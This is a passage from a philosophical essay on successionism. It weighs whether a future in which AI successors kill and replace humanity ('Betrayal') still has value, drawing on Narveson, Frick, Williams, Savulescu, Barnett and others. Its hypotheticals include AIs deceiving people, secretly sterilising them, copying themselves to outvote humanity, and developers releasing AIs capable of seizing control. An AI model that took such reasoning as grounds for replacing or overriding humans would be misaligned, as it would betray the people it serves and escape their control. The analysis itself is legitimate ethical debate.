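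The September 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers is mainly concerned with what people at AI companies might do if they believe the utilitarian argument. The essay claims that a large share of those involved in AI development lean towards total utilitarianism, and that they could accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. It cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent would accept it because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and most of the essay's other evidence is about company leaders' ties to effective altruism, which are weak evidence of what those leaders would do if faced with the choice. The commentary acknowledges that perhaps none of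 them would endorse extinction.

Impartial utilitarianism could plausibly lead developers to betray humanity. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, some developers might believe that this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of welfare, and so release AIs capable of taking control. They could do this without wanting anyone to die, as long as they thought the risk was worth taking. With 10¹⁷ life-years at stake, a utilitarian could accept a very large risk.

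This is a good reason to keep such a decision out of the hands of a few people, and it may be a reason for developers to act as if Betrayal were worthless. But it does not lower the value of the successors' lives, since a belief can be dangerous to act on and still be true. The essay also objects that utilitarian impartiality, which extends even to one's own children, seems cold and inhuman, and that most of the public rejects it. These objections do bear on premise (a). The essay instead recommends Eigenism, the view that a person should weight others' well-being by how closely connected she is to them. That would reduce the weight of AI successors, perhaps by a great deal. But a stranger's well-being still counts for something on this view, and so would the successors' if they had any connection to the people they replaced.

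## How far the preferences of existing people count

Some commenters resist the utilitarian ranking of the four futures by asking whose preferences there are to satisfy. This argument appeared in comments on Barnett's 2025 post on AI and human extinction and on an essay that rejected successionism.

1. Only the preferences of beings that actually exist count.
2. AI successors that nobody has created have no preferences, not even a preference to be created.
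3. Most people alive today strongly want humanity to continue.
4. So nobody loses anything if the successors never exist, while replacing humanity takes away something that living people want very much.

One commenter compares humanity to a couple choosing between having a baby and getting a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer from never existing, but the couple want the baby, and that gives them a reason to have it. Their choice isn't unfair to the robot, because the robot doesn't exist yet. The commenter argues that wanting human descendants is not speciesist for the same reason.

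This wish is more than a fear of death. The commenter mentions the film *Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Its characters can still live out their lives, but they despair at the prospect of a world without people.

On this argument, Continued is far better than Betrayal, because Betrayal frustrates both the wish to live and the wish for humanity to go on. Empty frustrates the same two wishes, but that does not automatically make it equal to Betrayal, because the comparison depends on what else living people want. Some would be glad if any part of their civilisation survived them, while others would prefer an empty universe to one inherited by their killers.

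### Making people happy and making happy people

The argument's philosophical basis predates the debate about AI. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued that utilitarians need not have as many happy children as possible. He took the utilitarian principle to mean that if a person exists, they should be as happy as possible, so it creates no duties to people who don't exist.

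Narveson illustrates this with an imaginary country, Fervia. Its king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise greatly, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will be any happier, so the king's subjects have no reason to be impressed. Narveson thinks that having a happy child raises the general happiness only in this empty sense, because the child did not exist before and so cannot be happier than before. A forecast of 10¹⁷ good life-years resembles the king's announcement, except that in Betrayal the existing people are also killed.

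Narveson accepts a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. If a couple have no child, there is no child they have failed to make happy. But if they knowingly have a child with a painful lifelong disease, there is someone whose suffering they could have prevented. He compares this to promising. People must keep the promises they make, but they need not make as many promises as possible just to keep them.

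His paper is less helpful to defenders of humanity than it first appears. He ends by asking whether there is any moral point in the existence of a human race as such, and he thinks that on utilitarian grounds there is not. He treats preferring a universe with people in it as a matter of taste. On his view, other people's tastes can still create duties for me, because duties rest on how our actions affect others. But he is concerned with effects on happiness, and the victims of Betrayal might die without learning that humanity is ending. The defence must therefore also assume that frustrating a preference is bad even if the person who holds it never finds out, which many preference utilitarians accept.

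Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, separates two versions of the procreation asymmetry. The familiar, normative version concerns our reasons for creating or not creating a being. On the evaluative version, adding a bad life makes the world worse, but adding a good one does not make it better. The no-addition claim needs the second half of the evaluative version. Frick argues that the normative version is more basic and explains the evaluative one.

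In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), Frick says he thinks philosophers have struggled to explain the asymmetry because they treat well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He holds instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. This places his theory between those that count only harm to particular people and those that add up everyone's welfare. A theory of the first kind has trouble with Shiller's climate example, where the people who suffer would not otherwise have existed. Frick can still object to the damage, because his condition requires only that somebody exist, and it can be a different person in each outcome.

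Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than its predecessors, but criticise Frick's attempt to derive both halves of the asymmetry from one conditional principle and two rules of inference. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that three conceptual errors undermine it. One concerns "state-regarding" reasons, which Frick introduces as reasons to bring valuable things into existence and later seems to understand differently.

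Even if nobody loses by not being created, it does not follow that nobody gains by being created. *Utilitarianism and Interests* accepts that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, but adds that it can still be good for her. If that is right, premise 2 is true but does not settle the matter, because creating the successors might do them good even though they would lose nothing by never existing.

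### Extinction that is bad only because of how it happens

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, reached a related position in 2025 by distinguishing going extinct from being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that only those harms make extinction bad. Further-loss views add that being extinct is bad too, for instance because happy people who could have lived never will. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most of their advocates oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about.

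The three positions disagree about how the last death changes a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. On an equivalence view, the catastrophe gets worse with each death and stops getting worse once everyone is dead. On a further-loss view, it becomes much worse at that point. On a pro-extinctionist view, things then start to improve.

Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, thinks that if a superintelligent AI persuaded everyone by honest argument to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing bad would necessarily have happened. But if the AI killed everyone with drones or engineered diseases, Torres thinks that would be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would have the most victims. Those victims would also suffer in a way that victims of smaller disasters do not, because they could not console themselves that the world would go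 on.

An equivalence view therefore condemns Betrayal for what it does to its victims as strongly as any view could. But it gives no independent weight to people's wish for humanity to continue. Suppose AIs secretly made everyone infertile, hid this with convincing artificial babies, and let everyone live out a happy life. Someone who counts preferences can say these people were robbed of something enormous, but an equivalence theorist has no suffering or early death to object to.

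An equivalence view also doesn't imply that the successors' lives are worthless. The claim that nothing is lost when humans are absent leaves open whether the existence of other beings is a gain. The word "extinction" is also ambiguous, because people disagree about what counts as human. Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that other longtermists count non-biological descendants with comparable moral status as human. Under such definitions, humanity might survive Betrayal.

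### Before the betrayal and after it

Premise 1 can mean two things. If it means that only beings who exist now count, then it would be fine to create people who will suffer terribly. One of the commenter's critics raised this objection, and the commenter replied that someone who suffers in the future will exist, whereas someone who is never created will not. This is a good reply, but it changes the premise to mean that the beings who count are all those who exist at any time in the outcome, which includes the successors in Betrayal.

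A woman who can prevent Betrayal can reasonably treat the successors' absence as no loss to them. Suppose she fails, and years later she is the last human alive, with a switch that would shut down every successor. Using it would bring nobody back. The successors now exist and want to go on living, so by the same reasoning that allowed her to prevent their creation, she should leave the switch alone. The two verdicts are consistent because each is about what she should do at the time. But she can foresee the second verdict today, which makes it hard for her to say now that their lives would be worth nothing.

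A harder problem is that the AIs plotting the betrayal must exist before it happens. If living people's wish for human descendants counts, so does the wish of existing AIs for AI descendants. People might greatly outnumber these AIs for now, but an AI that made 10 billion copies of itself, all wanting an AI civilisation, could outnumber humanity before it had harmed anyone. The defender might refuse to count preferences that somebody created to gain a majority. She would then need a rule that does not also exclude the preferences of children whose parents raised them to share a faith.

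The critic also objected that the real choice is between two populated futures. If there will be somebody either way, we should ask whether humans or AIs would have fewer frustrated preferences. The commenter answered that people could also choose to have no descendants. They could, but that does not tell us how Continued compares with Betrayal. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends the asymmetry but still holds that we can be required to ensure that future people have better rather than worse lives. On a view like his, someone comparing a human future with an AI one may have to consider how well the successors would live.

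Pummer also tries to avoid the conclusion that we should create nobody. If suffering counts against creating a life and happiness never counts in favour, Empty is better than any future that contains some suffering. He therefore argues that happiness can make it acceptable to create a life that includes suffering, without making it a duty. This would let people create happy successors, but it wouldn't by itself excuse killing anyone to make room for them.

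A separate exchange was about whether possible beings can have preferences. The commenter held that a preference is part of someone, like an arm or a leg, so it can't exist if the person doesn't. He also pointed out that we don't count hypothetical votes in an election. His opponent replied that engineers design bridges to bear the weight of people who have not been born. He argued that a sufficiently detailed description of a being determines what it would prefer, just as a program has a definite result even if no computer ever runs it. He said he was objecting to the claim that hypothetical votes have no content, not necessarily to the decision to ignore them.

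They may therefore have disagreed less than they thought. We can know that happy successors would approve of their own existence and still ask whether that approval should count. The comparison with elections doesn't settle that question, because ordinary elections don't decide whether most of the voters will exist.

The commenter had another argument, based on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey takes from Plato the idea that you cannot desire what you think you already have. A person who is certain that she was born can therefore wish she hadn't been, but she can't wish that she had been. It would follow that coming into existence can be bad for someone but never good. But by the same reasoning, a man who is certain that his daughter is alive could not prefer that to her being dead. He obviously does prefer it, even though he can no longer long for it.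 If preferring means ranking one outcome above another, a successor can likewise prefer its life to never having lived.

### Why adding successors cannot simply be neutral

People find it strongly intuitive that adding happy beings makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick quotes John Broome, a philosopher and economist who still felt this intuition after arguing against it for almost 15 years. Broome observes that when people judge the value of safer roads, they consider those whose lives would be saved but ignore the descendants they would have, even though the descendants' total well-being is usually much greater.

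His difficulty with the idea is logical. Suppose living people fare equally well in three futures. In None, there are no successors. In Low, successors exist with a welfare of 1 each. In High, the same successors have a welfare of 2 each.

1. If adding happy beings is neutral, Low is exactly as good as None.
2. For the same reason, High is exactly as good as None.
3. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third are as good as each other, so Low and High are equally good.
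4. But High is better than Low, because it contains the same beings and is better for every successor and worse for nobody.

Since the last two steps contradict each other, neutrality cannot mean "exactly as good".

Defenders can avoid this problem by saying that futures with and without successors are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A life as a poet and a life as a lawyer may be like this. Adding a pound to the lawyer's salary makes the lawyer's life slightly better, but not better than the poet's. In the same way, Low and High can each be incomparable with None even though High is better than Low.

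The escape has a drawback, which Broome calls the "greediness" of neutrality. We can see it if we assume there are as many successors as living people and compare these futures.

| Future | Welfare of each living person | Welfare of each successor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | No successors |
| Low | 6 | 1 |
| Harm | 5 | 3 |

Low and Harm contain the same beings, but Harm has more total welfare and shares it more equally, so many people would judge it better than Low. Low is not worse than None, because adding successors is neutral. It follows that Harm is not worse than None either, since otherwise Low, which is worse than Harm, would also be worse than None. But moving from None to Harm imposes a loss on living people and adds successors. If the loss is bad and the addition is neutral, the combined change ought to be bad. Yet Harm is not worse than None, so the supposedly neutral addition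 has offset the loss.

With bigger numbers, the same reasoning applies to mass killing. Consider three futures, called None, Low and Betrayal. In None, living people finish their lives and nobody follows them. In Low, they finish their lives and are followed by 10¹⁵ successors whose lives are barely worth living. In Betrayal, the living people are killed, but the same successors get 10¹⁷ good life-years. If we compare futures with the same inhabitants by adding up their welfare, Betrayal is better than Low, and so it is not worse than None. Someone who set out to give priority to living people then cannot say that killing all of them made the outcome worse.

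She can block this by denying that the successors' gains can make up for the killing, even when the same beings exist in both futures. She may well be right, but then her case rests on the wrong done to the victims, and the claim that adding successors is neutral contributes little to it.

Frick instead challenges the principle that how two outcomes compare does not depend on what other options there are. Low may be as good as None when High is unavailable, but worse than None when High is available, because anyone who creates the successors should then give them the better lives. The three comparisons then never all hold at once, so the contradiction disappears. But on a view like this, finding out that Gift had been possible could lower the value of Betrayal without changing the lives of anyone in it.

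Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, also considers why humanity should last if we have no reason to create happy people. He explores the answer that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response. *Human extinction and conditional value* classes theories of this kind as "additional value views", because they count something in addition to the welfare of future lives. Someone who argues this way no longer relies on what living people want. If humanity has final value, an AI civilisation might have it too.

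### Which preferences qualify

The commenters treat the wish for humanity to continue as a basic preference that needs no justification. But many philosophers who count preferences exclude some, and two well-known exclusions are relevant here.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, distinguished in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are about what a person will enjoy herself, and external preferences, which are about what others should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their votes gives the swimmers more than an equal say, because it adds other people's support to the swimmers' own interest. Counting racists' votes for others to have less creates the same kind of inequality.

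The wish not to be killed is clearly personal, but a wish that humans should still exist in a million years is mostly external, since nobody alive now expects to be there. Excluding external preferences would therefore remove much of what premise 3 adds to the ordinary case against killing. Some of it would remain, because wishes about what happens after one's death can still be personal. A composer may want her work to be heard after she dies, and a mother's hopes for her children are so much a part of her own life that it seems odd to call them external.

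The economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences that express hostility, such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought utilitarian morality is based on good will towards others, so it gives us no reason to help people satisfy their ill will. Wanting humanity to last expresses no ill will, so it easily passes this test, but a wish for the successors to suffer for what their ancestors did would fail it.

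Barnett finds the wish suspect for another reason. He compares people who value the human species above its individual members to a nationalist who puts the nation's survival above the welfare of everyone who lives there. If most people wanted their own race to continue and others to die out, few of us would accept that this preference needed no justification.

Wanting one's own group to last can be unobjectionable. Speakers of a dying language wrong nobody by wanting their grandchildren to speak it. The wish becomes objectionable when satisfying it means depriving other people of something, such as the freedom to have children. Wanting human descendants is like the language case as long as no AIs have interests. Once some do, it matters what we would do to them to satisfy that wish. This leaves open whether loyalty to the human species is justified in itself.

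One reader of the essay against successionism argued that having an innate preference is different from endorsing it. He gave the example of his inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another replied that this urge gets in the way of the first reader's other aims, while a preference for one's own kind need not. The first reader thought it could, because he wanted happiness and variety of experience in all their forms, and a world with room only for humans would contain less of both.

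### Three kinds of standing

Suppose that the wish for humanity to continue does qualify. It could still play at least three different roles in judging a future.

The preferences of existing people could be one input among many, but the result would still depend on whether one accepts the asymmetry, the view that only frustrated preferences count. If the successors live for 100 years each, the 10¹⁷ life-years in Betrayal belong to 10¹⁵ minds, or 125,000 for each person alive today. If the satisfied preferences of all these minds count equally with ours, each human preference would have to be 125,000 times as strong as a successor's to balance them. If only frustrated preferences count, the successors' contentment counts for nothing, and the preferences of the 8 billion victims may decide the matter.

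Living people could instead have a right to refuse. The number of others who would benefit then matters much less, just as a surgeon may not take a patient's organs without consent, however many people they would save. Contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, offers one way to develop this idea. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns infers that extinction would not be wrong if it had no unwanted effects on living people. Betrayal does have such effects, so her argument would not excuse it. But a right to refuse limits what others may do, and does little to settle what the result is worth. For example, parents who conceive a child by deceiving a sperm donor may wrong him, but this does not make the child's life less valuable.

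One of Barnett's critics doubts that even the consent of everyone alive would be enough. He argues that living people have inherited obligations to the past and the future, and have no right to trade away the influence of future generations. If he is right, Gift is also open to objection, although it involves no deception.

The most ambitious view is that human preferences are the source of value. A commenter on the essay against successionism wrote that units of utility are not objective and are simply "what we want". On this view, if nobody alive wants anything that Betrayal contains, then it has zero value. But this follows only if "we" means people alive now. If value comes from whatever any valuer cares about, the successors are a source of value too.

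Barnett argues against the restriction by extending his comparison with the succession of human generations. Each generation's particular values die with it, he says, so losing ours to AIs might not be much worse. His critic replies that people share far more with their grandchildren, through genes and culture, than they are likely to share with an AI. Barnett answers that AIs will learn from human data and so will not be arbitrary strangers. Neither has measured how similar AIs would be to us. If similarity is what matters, successors who shared most human values would have most of the value of human descendants, and it would be hard to justify giving them zero value.

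### What living people want

How much living people's preferences support the defence depends on what those preferences are. The commenters say the wish for humanity to continue is strong and nearly universal, but they cite no polls. Another participant guesses that people's wishes for what comes after them vary so widely that no outcome would please more than half of them.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants generally thought that extinction should be prevented. The researchers also asked them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants had to say whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who cares intensely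 about the survival of humanity should choose the second difference, because humanity can recover from the smaller disaster.

"The Psychology of Existential Risk: Moral Judgments about Human Extinction" (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad, meaning that going from a catastrophe that kills 80% of people to one that kills everyone is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to the one that kills 80%. In the standard version, only about a quarter of British participants thought so. The figure rose to nearly half when the disaster made people infertile instead of killing them, and to about three-quarters when participants were told that survivors would go on to a much better future. The paper concludes that people who picture a catastrophe tend to focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. On this evidence, most people do care whether humanity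 lasts, but how much they care depends on what they are asked to imagine. None of these outcomes included AI successors, so the study doesn't show whether people would regard them as a partial replacement for humanity.

A survey of effective altruists came a little closer to that question by asking whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. About 47 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent agreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, more agreed (37 per cent) than disagreed (30 per cent). Effective altruists are far from typical, and a person can think that digital minds will matter enormously without wanting them to replace anyone. Still, the results suggest that some people who take AI risk very seriously do not dismiss the value of an AI future.

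Barnett thinks behaviour is better evidence than opinion. He argues that if people cared more about humanity's long-term survival than about themselves, they would save a large part of their income for future generations, and they don't. The commenter replied that people spend their money on themselves because they reasonably expect that saving it would make no difference to humanity's survival. He thinks that, given a vote, they would refuse to trade a much greater risk of extinction for a few extra years of life. That seems a fair reply to the argument from saving. But his imagined vote has a similar weakness, because a single vote is unlikely to decide the result, so people could vote on principle with little effect on their own chance of getting the extra years.

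Barnett also proposes a thought experiment. In the first scenario, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonise the world. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, after which a completely separate population of humans takes over. He suspects that most people would choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

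People probably would choose the first scenario, but the test changes too many things at once. The first scenario offers 98 more years, a far better life and an easier death, so people would choose it even if they cared a good deal about humanity's survival. The humans in the second scenario are also strangers, not anyone's children. In a fairer test, everyone would get the same 100 years and people would choose only who should come next. One could then ask how many of those years they would give up to have human descendants instead of aliens. The commenters need only show that people prefer human descendants to AI ones, and Barnett's scenarios don't rule that out.

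### The cost of a ten-year pause

Barnett's most concrete argument is that delaying AI for the sake of living people could go against their own preferences. He supposes that AI carries a 2 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that pausing development for ten years would halve that risk. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If advanced AI could have saved them, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population. It would also lower everyone's risk of being killed by AI by one percentage point, preventing about 82 million expected deaths.

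Even if the estimate is right, it shows only that living people might accept some risk of Betrayal in exchange for a chance of longer lives. Betrayal would still be just as bad for its victims.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI would prevent every death during those ten years, including those in the first months and those from accidents and violence. If AI could prevent fewer than about 12 per cent of them, the pause would save more lives than were lost to the delay. The estimate depends just as much on how long the rescued people would live. Barnett expects medicine to extend lives greatly. But if people killed by AI would lose 40 good years each, and people saved by AI medicine would gain fewer than about five, the pause would save more good years than were lost to the delay.

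The size of the reduction in risk is also disputed. The 2 per cent figure came from an old post by one of Barnett's critics, who had offered it as an easily defended minimum, not as his real estimate. The critic expects a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. He accepts that pausing would be a mistake if the reduction were less than about one point a year and future lives counted for nothing. On Barnett's figures, the pause breaks even when it lowers the risk by 8.3 points over the decade.

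Giving weight to people's wish for humanity to continue helps the case for a pause less than one might expect. On Barnett's other assumptions, accepting 680 million deaths to avoid a 1 per cent risk of extinction is justified only if extinction is as bad as 68 billion deaths, more than eight times the number of people alive. Living people would have to care about the loss of humanity's future over seven times as much as about all their own lives combined. Neither the surveys nor their behaviour suggests that they do.

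The estimate also averages over people with very different amounts to gain. A typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4 per cent chance of dying before he is 45. The critic, who is in his mid-twenties, thinks he is more likely than that to be killed by AI in the next 20 years, and considers a slowdown to be in his own interest. He says he would be much more opposed to one if he expected to die of old age within five years.

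## Partiality towards humanity

One way for living people to object to Betrayal is to count preferences. Someone could also say that she is human, that she cares more about humans than about whatever might replace them, and that she ranks the four futures accordingly. A successor would presumably rank them differently, and she need not think the successor is mistaken.

People often judge outcomes in this way. Two fathers whose daughters are waiting for the same donated kidney each hope that their own daughter will get it, and neither expects the other to share his hope. Each is making a claim about agent-relative value, which is easier to defend than the claim that his daughter's life is worth more from everyone's point of view. But the agent-relative claim goes further than the usual view that parents may do more for their own children than for other people's, because a father could accept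 that view and still think the two outcomes equally good.

### Bernard Williams on the human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016) reconstructs and supports in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams starts by denying that the universe has a point of view, the standpoint from which Sidgwick had weighed everyone's good. He thinks there is no cosmic scale of importance on which anything, including humanity, could rank high or low. Humans matter more to us, and since our ethics comes from us, much of it unsurprisingly concerns us.

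Williams then argues that "it's a human being" can be a reason in itself. If somebody asks why a firefighter went back into a burning house, "there was someone in there" is a complete answer. Racists and sexists seldom reason like this. They either discriminate without stating a reason or, when pressed, offer a rationalisation, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. People who favour human beings do so openly, for example when they campaign for human rights, and usually give no further reason. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they are free of prejudice.

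They could also point to the human capacity for language or culture. But insects do astonishing things too, and it is hard to explain why language is better without appealing to the cosmic scale again. We probably prize language and culture largely because they are ours. If so, the justification depends on the attachment to humanity it was meant to support.

Williams puts the same question to his opponents, whom he calls personists. They hold that a being counts because of a property such as sentience, rationality or moral agency, and that its species is irrelevant. If they pick those properties because people care about them, they have the same reason to include being human, which people also care about. If they say those properties are simply better, they too are relying on the cosmic scale.

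Some philosophers appeal to an imaginary impartial observer, who takes in everyone's experience and judges without favour. Williams argues that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would be in "an unendurable nightmare" and would want to annihilate the planet. He would rather start from the sympathies we already have and extend them. Those sympathies include concern for other animals, which he regards as a human disposition.

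Williams's essay ends with aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that the universe would be improved by removing our prejudices, or by removing us. He suspects that a personist might have to help them. For everyone else, the question becomes whose side one is on, and he compares loyalty to the species with the loyalty of people whose culture a stronger group wants to dominate or absorb. He acknowledges that much lying and violence go with such loyalties. He finds the case difficult if the aliens would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Betrayal by AI is easier to condemn than that, because anyone can object to killing without appealing to species.

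If Williams is right, a utilitarian who values the successors' 10¹⁷ life-years is expressing one human concern among others, exactly as well founded as loyalty to humanity. A person who feels sympathy for the successors isn't making the mistake that Williams attacks, and the human outlook he defends already includes concern for non-human creatures. Grau, who finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling, says that being human can be morally relevant even if a non-human animal has equal or higher moral status in some circumstances. He doesn't try to settle how much being human should count, so his defence allows a human to rank Betrayal below Continued without committing anyone to ranking it as low as Empty.

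### The objections of Savulescu and Singer

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu calls Williams's essay the most sophisticated defence of the widespread view that favours humans, but argues that this view is a prejudice like any other. He says that racists happen to offer rationalisations but could simply cite race, and that people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations too, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary.

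That seems right as a reading of Williams, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. A racist who dropped the false science and just said "they're not my kind" would be no better. Williams mentions another difference. Oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves, whereas other animals never will. This may help explain why preferring humans to cows doesn't look like racism, but it doesn't apply to AI successors, who could speak for themselves from the beginning.

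Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary. It depends on the ability to interbreed or on a pattern of chromosomes, and nobody means either of these when they say that human beings have value. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species can't be what matters to us.

Grau answers that he means the everyday concept of a human being, which people had long before they knew about genes. Silicon neighbours would still be human beings in that sense. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it weakens the boundary between humans and AIs. If someone made of silicon can count as human because she has grown up among us, taken a job and buried her parents, then an AI that shared our lives might count too. The successors in Gift might have lived with people for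 decades before the handover. Any successors in Betrayal who dealt with humans only to deceive them would have a much weaker claim, because they had not shared our lives rather than because they were made of silicon.

Savulescu also says that our practices show we value personhood more than humanity, because we disconnect the feeding tubes of people who have permanently lost consciousness. Grau doubts this means we don't value their lives. As a counterexample, he borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A human corpse has no sentience or rationality, yet people treat it with a respect they don't show dead cattle.

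A third objection is to Williams's account of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. Savulescu thinks this makes reasons depend too much on what people happen to want. He holds that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not they care, and he objects that on Williams's view parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau points out that Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects among a person's motives, and allowed imagination and deliberation to change them. Parents who feel nothing for a child may have many other motives from which they could come to care.

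Grau's better reply is that the dispute may not matter here. Even if some reasons don't depend on anyone's motives, one of them could be a reason for human beings to care about humanity, just as one might be a reason for parents to care about their children. Savulescu would need to show that such reasons favour sentience or rationality and never kinship, and according to Grau he doesn't try.

Savulescu and Singer object that Williams's impartial observer notices only suffering, and that an observer who also felt the world's happiness might be glad that the planet exists. Grau thinks the pleasures would be little consolation to anyone who felt all the pain. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make all of humanity happy, and Alyosha says he wouldn't.

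Betraying humanity is a similar case, with 8 billion victims, and people who agree with Alyosha should certainly refuse to bring it about. But Alyosha is deciding whether to build such a world. Someone born into it later could share his horror at how it began and still think it good that her neighbours are happy.

The two critics respond differently to the aliens. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality required them to give way. Grau thinks this misses Williams's question, which was whether an impartial moralist could find a *moral* justification for resisting. Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams expected to embarrass him. He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever decide that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were true, he says, we should have the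 courage to ignore our tribal instincts and side with what is right.

Nothing in the description of Betrayal suggests that it meets Singer's condition that killing everyone was the only way to avoid much greater misery, so a person could agree with him about the aliens and still fight the AIs. Grau doubts that philosophers will ever fully resolve the disagreement, because he traces it to a difference in sensibility. Some people are willing to revise ordinary attitudes when a moral theory requires it, while others take those attitudes as evidence against the theory.

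### The alien fleet and the family

The blogger Scott Alexander isn't sure that the future should be human. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) starts with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital beings. Alexander can imagine being content to see AIs inherit the galaxy if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy.

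He then imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet and learn from its translated messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably they are conscious and have hopes of their own. Alexander asks whether humans should defeat them if we found a way to, such as a microbe or a computer virus. He bets that even Page would take the human side. He doubts that this is speciesism, since it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

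His deciding reason is that the aliens would violate the basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. On this account, loyalty to humanity adds very little to the case for siding with the humans. A neutral bystander from a third planet could side with them for the same reason, and would have to side with the aliens if humans were the invaders.

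The comparison with colonists also shows that one can strongly condemn a past wrong without giving anyone zero value. A Native American today can regard the conquest as an enormous crime, wish it had never happened, and mourn a world that nobody can restore. But it would be odd for her to conclude that the lives of the settlers' great-great-grandchildren were worth nothing.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery relies more directly on partiality in an essay against successionism. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits. She would not choose to have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She criticises successionists for asking people to be glad of such a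 replacement and to choose it.

One of Panickssery's readers asked whether she would replace randomly chosen strangers with smarter, kinder and happier people, and hoped that the answer was no. Presumably it is. Most of us think it monstrous to kill someone to replace them with a better person, so much of the family example's force comes from the wrongness of killing and sterilising people. Another of her examples comes closer to isolating the preference for one's own kind. She is content that apes evolved gradually into humans, but she would object if apes had kept llamas for meat and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over the planet. But this example also involves a wrong, because the llamas sterilise the apes, presumably without their consent.

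We can separate partiality from wrongdoing by changing the asteroid case so that the bunker has room for either a thousand human children or a thousand AIs, all innocent, whose lives would go equally well. Many people would choose the children at once and would not feel that they owed the AIs an argument. This seems defensible, and if it is, partiality towards humans has some independent weight.

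### From "less" to "nothing"

Now suppose that there are no children to save. The bunker can hold the thousand AIs or stand empty. A person who chose the children because she cares more about humans has no similar reason to leave it empty, since no human would benefit.

Ordinary partiality works the same way. A mother may save her own son from a river before she saves two other boys, but if her son is safe on the bank, she doesn't watch the others drown. Her love gives her a reason to put him first when she can't help everyone, but no reason to think that a stranger's child is worthless. This kind of love can explain a preference for Continued over Betrayal, because human descendants compete with the successors in that choice. It cannot explain indifference between Betrayal and Empty, because every human being now alive dies in both.

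A person could arrive at zero value for these successors by adding the premise that only the good of human beings ever gives a human a reason to care. But that premise, which Williams would not have accepted, would also remove any reason to care about a whale or a dog except for its effect on people.

She could instead say that things matter to a person only through her attachments, and that she has none to the successors. This is more plausible, and it resembles the way people regard other families' heirlooms. But people send money to earthquake victims in countries they have never thought about before, so concern often seems to come before attachment. Attachments also change. One of Panickssery's readers says he would want to meet a proposed successor before accepting it, and to feel the joy he feels when watching a child play and learn. He thinks it entirely possible that people could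 create beings who deserve and receive more love than humans do. If attachment confers value, a person who gives the successors zero value because she has no attachment to them might come to value them after getting to know them.

Or she could say that taking any comfort in what the killers gained would be disloyal to the dead. A widow need not be pleased that her husband's murderer is thriving. This objection depends on the murder rather than on species, since it would apply equally to human killers.

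### Scheffler on why later generations matter to us

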